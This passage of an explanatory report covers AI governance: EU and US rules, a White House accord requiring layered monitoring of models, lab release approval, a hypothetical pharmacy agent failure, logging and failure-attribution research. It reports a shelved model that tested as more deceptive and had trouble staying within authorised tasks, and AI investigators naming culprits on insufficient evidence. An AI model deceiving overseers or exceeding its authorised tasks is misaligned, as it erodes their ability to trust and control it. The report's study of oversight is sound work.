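This resembles a British bank's responsibilities map, but no regulator has to approve the people named, and the code sets no personal penalty for doing the job badly. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable before it releases a model.

Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must still meet the legal duties behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, access to it, or its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall works poorly if anyone can download the model, because copies will remain in circulation.

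### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish information about how they manage risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The fullest duties in these laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

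DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except for one requirement in Illinois. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill set specific tests of the auditor's independence, including limits on financial ties.

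The audit is useful because Illinois also requires developers to implement the safety frameworks they publish, so an outsider can check whether a company did what it promised. But a company that promises little can pass more easily. An annual audit may also come months after a release, and the auditor cannot hold back a model the way a Qualified Person can hold back a batch of medicine.

The federal government has no such power either. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit models for security review before release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the process is voluntary and the order requires no licence or approval.

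### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

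1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

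The order of these dates is a little odd. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee could meet on the day those standards are due, when it would have almost no evidence of whether they work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Senior executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai, signed the Accord by name. American chief executives similarly sign a certificate with their company's accounts, and a false certificate can lead to prison. The Accord, however, creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

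The fourth layer could still matter because a board committee that must see problems fixed has a good reason to delay a release, and directors can overrule a chief executive. An auditor who finds a fault can only report it and hope the directors act.

### Who approves a release inside the companies

No regulator approves frontier models in advance, so companies set out in their own policies who does. They revise these policies often. The versions compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025).

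| Company | Who approves | Who else can object or intervene | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board sees the decision | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, with feedback on them |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, and a board committee can reverse the decision | Reports to the advisory group, and its recommendations and reasoning |
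| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Members of that body | A *safety case*, a written argument that the risks are acceptable |

Anthropic comes closest to making one named person responsible for its AI systems. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so outsiders know whom to ask. But Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, so he was not an independent judge of the models he helped to build.

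Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can reject its advisory group's advice or decide without it. The group is roughly like a Secretary of Defense whom the president consults about a nuclear launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee does have a veto, since OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

At Google DeepMind, a council approves the safety case for a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. If the council decides by majority vote, the outcome may not depend on any one member's vote, but a record of the votes would show who contributed to the decision.

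### The release OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in *alignment* tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

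OpenAI held the model back although no law required it to, which is good evidence that a company can stop its own release even when doing so is expensive. But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results, so it could have lowered the standard instead. The case also gives little evidence of how many models should have been stopped but were not.

### Three dismissed researchers

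Internal checks depend on employees being willing to report bad news. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*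 (2026).

The two accounts may be at least partly compatible. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher could reveal one while trying to help an evaluator. Without knowing what the three disclosed and what the policies allowed, it is hard to say who is right. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less.

Whistleblower law might not help in a case like this. California's law protects people who disclose serious dangers or violations to regulators or to their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and METR is neither. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and similar protections in the Illinois law, but an outside evaluator often needs to have ordinary technical conversations with staff long before anyone has a violation to report. The auditors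 whom the Accord's signatories are about to hire will face the same difficulty. A written rule on what staff may tell auditors would protect both the company's employees and its secrets.

### Developers, deployers and users

Even a developer with an excellent release process does not control everything that happens to a model afterwards. For example, a software company might buy access to the model and turn it into a tool for ranking job applications, which an employer then uses to reject someone.

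| Party | What it knows best | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model's limits and known failures | The model |
| Software company | How the tool instructs the model and presents its scores | The tool |
| Employer | The job, and how much weight the score gets | Whether to use the tool, and who reviews its rankings |
| Applicant | Their own qualifications | Nothing directly |

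*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the first three the developer, the deployer and the user. The AI Act uses different terms, and under it the employer would be the deployer. Regulators usually hold the user responsible because they assume it understands the risks of its own business and can control them.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the employer may not know about a risk: the supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only in combination, as when a quirk of the model and a setting in the tool are harmless separately but harmful together. Unlike the firms at the Hyatt Regency, all three companies could do their own work competently and still produce a fault that none would have found alone.

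They therefore argue for dividing duties according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The employer would still be primarily responsible, but the developer and the software company would also have duties. This is close to Davies's "fundamental law". Microsoft, which sells AI at several points in this chain, funded the research, though the proposal would give companies like it more duties.

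Assigning duties according to what each company knows can reward a company for not looking for problems. The software company might avoid testing its tool on older applicants so that it could truthfully say it knew of no problem. The rule works only if companies must also answer for what they should have found out, as military commanders and managers at British banks must. Suppliers would also need a duty to pass on what they learn.

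Dividing responsibility can hurt the victim too. If the rejected applicant has to prove how much each of three companies knew, they will probably give up. One solution is to make the employer pay first and let it recover the money from its suppliers. That is close to the strict liability Cooper and colleagues favour, but it leaves a small employer to argue with a very large developer.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to a harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Different companies may be able to provide different responses. If a hiring tool harms an applicant, the employer can stop using it immediately. But if the fault is in the model, only the developer can correct it at the source, and the developer may never learn that the applicant exists.

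## Tracing a harmful AI output to the people behind it

A rule that divides responsibility among companies by what each knew and controlled works only if someone can establish those facts afterwards. A hypothetical example shows how much must be recorded.

An online pharmacy runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer. A customer called Nadia asks how to take the methotrexate tablets her doctor prescribed for arthritis. She should take them once a week, but the assistant tells her to take them every day, which could kill her.

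Four AI agents worked on the reply.

1. A reading agent identified the medicine and the question.
2. A search agent fetched the pharmacy's own summary sheet on methotrexate, in which an employee had typed "daily" instead of "weekly".
3. A writing agent turned the sheet into a short, friendly reply.
4. A checking agent compared the reply with the sheet, found that they agreed, and sent it.

Nadia's prescription said "once a week", but the checking agent could not open it. A manager had withdrawn the agent's access to prescriptions in March to protect customers' privacy.

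### Seven records

Before release, the pharmacy tested the assistant on 500 questions. It got three wrong, all among the 20 questions about weekly medicines. The person who approved the release saw only the overall score of 99.4%.

| Record | In Nadia's case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer had updated the model two days earlier | Whether the update contributed |
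| System instructions (the pharmacy's standing orders to the model) | "Keep replies under 50 words" | Whether the pharmacy's own orders squeezed out a warning |
| Retrieved documents | The sheet with the typing error | Whether the error came from the pharmacy or the model |
| Each agent's messages and tool calls (requests to other software) | The checking agent consulted only the faulty sheet | Which agent brought in the error, and which let it through |
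| Permissions | No access to prescriptions | Whether the checking agent could have caught the error |
| Test results seen before release | 99.4%, with no mention of weekly medicines | What the approver knew |
| Named approver of each change | One name each for the sheet, the permission, the update and the release | Whom to ask for the reasons |

The pharmacy has to keep copies of what the model read at the time, because the page behind a link can change. If somebody corrects the sheet that evening, an investigator who follows a link to it a week later will find the right dose and may conclude that the model invented the wrong one.

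Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes records that let an investigator replay a decision from those that let the investigator judge it. The first four records in the table might be enough to reproduce the assistant's reply. The other three help to show whether anyone should have let it answer such questions. Solozobov argues that multi-agent systems are the hardest to document because the evidence is scattered among components and companies. This is an analysis, not yet an experimental result.

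Experiments support keeping the contents of the agents' work. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems. An AI investigator named the faulty step 30% of the time with full records and about 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) planted faults in simulated workflows and asked five models to find them. The models found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases when they had all the data. With only the fields that common monitoring formats cover, they still noticed nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

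### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different rule. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

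These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they may not cover Nadia's case even then. Software that recommends doses may count as high-risk, but a general customer assistant that happens to answer a question about doses might not.

The Act also leaves open most of what a log must contain, except for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the log must record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. A pharmacy could perhaps meet that requirement without recording who withdrew a permission.

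Six months is also a short time to keep records that a lawsuit may need. If Nadia's family sues after seven months, the pharmacy may lawfully have deleted the conversation. The pharmacy doesn't control the developer's logs, so it would need a contract that gives it access to them. Article 25 of the Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs.

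### Identifying agents and what they may do

If the search agent belongs to an outside company and passes part of its work to another agent, the pharmacy's log might contain only a name such as "search-helper-2", which anyone could have chosen. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with the OpenClaw agent, whose operator nobody could identify.

Researchers have proposed giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number as well as a model name. The identifier's record would identify the model version, the operator, and someone who can shut the agent down. A registry could keep the operator's name confidential and release it only to a court or regulator.

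A record of delegated authority would add who gave the agent its powers, for what purpose, until when, and whether the agent may pass them on. For example, the pharmacy might let the search agent read summary sheets until 31 December and forbid it to share that access. If sharing were allowed, the second agent's record would refer back to the first's and grant no wider powers. Digital signatures would make the records hard to forge. An investigator could then follow the records from the last agent back to a person.

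People who want to cause harm would have a reason to run agents without identifiers, so the scheme depends on websites and payment companies refusing such agents. An identifier also wouldn't show whether someone used their authority sensibly. For example, the manager who withdrew the checking agent's access to prescriptions was entitled to do so.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even when records are complete, someone has to read them to find the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. It defined the fault as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Among methods that used language models to find the fault, the best at naming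 the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at naming the step only 14.2%.

Results on this benchmark, called Who&When, have since improved a great deal. The benchmark has two parts, one with teams that an algorithm designed and one with a team that people built, which produces much longer logs.

| Test | Correct step, 2025 | Correct step, best of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-designed teams | 25.5% | 55.2% |
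| Who&When, hand-built team | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, with planted errors | – | 91.4% |

The 55.2% comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). Their system first turns the log into a map of which agent relied on whose work, then uses it to trace the error backwards. In Nadia's case, a model that reads the raw log might stop at the writing agent, where the wrong dose first reached a reply, whereas following the map would lead back to the sheet. The system named the right agent 71.2% of the time.

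The other two figures come from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small network to spot faulty steps from a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% on the hand-built team just by asking Claude Opus 4.8. But its percentages fit a sample of only 28 logs, so 39.3% would be 11 right answers.

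The 91.4% is less impressive than it looks, because Jin and colleagues trained their network on other cases from the same benchmark, and planting an error can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent wrote no reasoning after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, but a typing error in a pharmacy's sheet leaves no such clue.

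Some failures may not have a faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm by replay a step that made failure unavoidable in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. The usual convention is to label the point where it stopped, so always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested.

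### Running the conversation again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished log is not enough to distinguish the cause of a failure from a coincidence. The developer updated the model two days before Nadia's question, which looks suspicious but may be irrelevant. To find out, an investigator can restore the system to its earlier state, change one thing and run it again.

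*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this into a test of AI investigators. The investigator chooses one step of a failed run and one replacement action, and the original agent carries on from there five times. The researchers also rerun the original action five times, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. If opening the official leaflet instead of the sheet gives the right dose in all five runs, and the original search gives it in one of five, the replacement has raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Across 62 failures, the replacements chosen by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average, though that model's lead over the others could be chance.

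Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs live, with one chance to step in before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the worst of the five at preventing them. A company should not assume that a good investigator will make a good checking agent.

Replay has practical limits too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that only 70 of 94 recorded coding runs could be reproduced exactly, since many of the others had printed random values. The pharmacy would also need a simulated copy of its systems so the rerun doesn't send Nadia the same message again.

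Even after a successful replay, investigators must still decide what counts as the fault. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest decisive mistake, which points to the search agent. Chen and colleagues instead assign a failure to a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed the chance. That points to the checking agent, unless the permissions record shows that it had no way to detect the mistake.

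### Gaps and diffusion in group decisions

The records may lead back to a panel that approved the release. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies which decision procedures leave somebody responsible for a bad outcome. It counts a person as responsible if they had an option that would have prevented the outcome *whatever the others did*. This is stricter than being pivotal, which only requires that a different choice would have prevented the outcome given what the others chose.

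A procedure has a *gap* if it can end badly with nobody responsible in this sense, and *diffusion* if it can end badly with two or more people responsible. (This is different from the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists study.)

Their example of diffusion is two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. Their example of a gap is clemency. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if the clemency board and the governor both agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone. Making the board decide first does not close the gap, because the board cannot guarantee the governor's agreement and the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal.

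Listing every combination of choices is a workable way to look for gaps when three people are involved, but 30 people or agents with two options each produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed in computer science, no efficient method can check every decision procedure of this kind for gaps. This is a reason to keep chains of approval short.

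### Three rules for a release panel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote, in that order, on whether the pharmacy releases a new version of the assistant, and each hears the earlier votes. Under majority rule, four combinations of votes would release a dangerous version.

| Ana | Ben | Carla | Who could have made sure it was not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
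| Yes | No | Yes | Carla |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ben and Carla |

If all three vote yes, Ana could not have stopped the other two from outvoting her, Ben's "no" would have left the decision to Carla, and the outcome was already settled when Carla voted. So majority voting can produce a gap, diffusion or a single responsible person, and the panel cannot know in advance which. If they vote at the same time, there is always a gap.

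This kind of gap does not clear anyone, since all three yes votes still count as causes on the Hart and Honoré test. But it gives each member the excuse that they could not have guaranteed a different result.

If each member has a veto, all three are always responsible for a bad release, since any of them could have blocked it. Members can use the same excuse again when the panel wrongly blocks a good version, such as one that would have caught the error in Nadia's reply. A release needs three yes votes, as clemency needs two, so no member can guarantee it unless the other two have already agreed.

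In a design with one final decider, Ana and Ben advise and Carla decides. Carla alone is responsible for any mistake in either direction, so there is no gap in responsibility and no diffusion of it. But the definition ignores what she knew. If Ana left the three failed questions out of her advice, it would be unfair to blame only Carla, and a record of the advice would show the omission.

The rule that assigns responsibility most clearly is not the most accurate. Suppose each person independently misjudges 10% of dangerous versions and 10% of good ones.

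| Rule | Dangerous version released | Good version blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, ignoring advice | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three vetoes | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Real panel members read the same test report and so tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having three. A decider who listens to good advice will also do better than 10%. Vetoes make the most sense when a bad release is much worse than a delay.

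### When the records run out

If the summary sheet was correct but the model still wrote "daily", the logs trace the error only as far as the model. Because training merges so many people's work, no record can show whose contribution produced that word. Singhal points out that a single flaw, such as one in the guidelines for ranking answers, can reach every company that uses the model.

Investigators who can't trace a model's wording to an author can still trace decisions, which can identify the people who accepted the risk of an error. Somebody at the developer approved the training data and set the pass mark for medical questions, and somebody at the pharmacy chose this model to talk about doses. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made such decisions as well as what the model did. If other pharmacies get the same wrong answer from the same model, the cause is probably at the developer.

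A more general objection is that a log records what happened but not who is to blame. The employee's typing error helped to cause the harm, but whether the employee deserves blame depends on factors such as workload and whether anyone was supposed to proofread the sheets. A list of duties drawn up in advance shows whether proofreading was someone's job, and confidential reports may reveal what people knew but never wrote down. The log is still useful because it rules out false accounts, such as a claim that the checking agent had read the prescription.

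An AI investigator may also name a culprit when the evidence does not support one. Zhu and Pu gave models records that fitted two origins equally well and told them they could answer "insufficient evidence". On the more detailed of these records, two of the five models named a single origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time, and never when told to rule out the alternatives first.

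The last objection is that detailed logs cost money and expose private information. Storage can be cheap. If the pharmacy has 100,000 conversations a day and each takes up a megabyte, six months of records come to about 18 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, storing them would cost around $360 a month. Simulated copies for replay and investigators' salaries would cost far more.

Solozobov describes three levels of record: a few required fields, abbreviated samples, and everything. Sampling works well for estimating how often the assistant makes mistakes but badly for tracing a particular one. If the pharmacy keeps a full record of one conversation in a hundred, Nadia's is almost certainly missing. The pharmacy would do better to keep full records of every conversation about doses and brief records of questions about delivery times.

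Privacy is harder, because the sensitive parts are often what an investigator needs. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the contents of the records and left their structure, the models did as badly as they had with the common monitoring formats. On real failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, accuracy fell from between 10% and 24% to zero. Deleting everything private would therefore defeat the purpose of keeping the records. The pharmacy could instead encrypt the contents, replace customers' names with codes, and require two people to approve each access. It could also delete the records on a fixed date unless somebody has complained. An earlier date would protect customers' privacy sooner, but it would also make it more likely that a complaint arrives after the records needed to explain the harm are gone.
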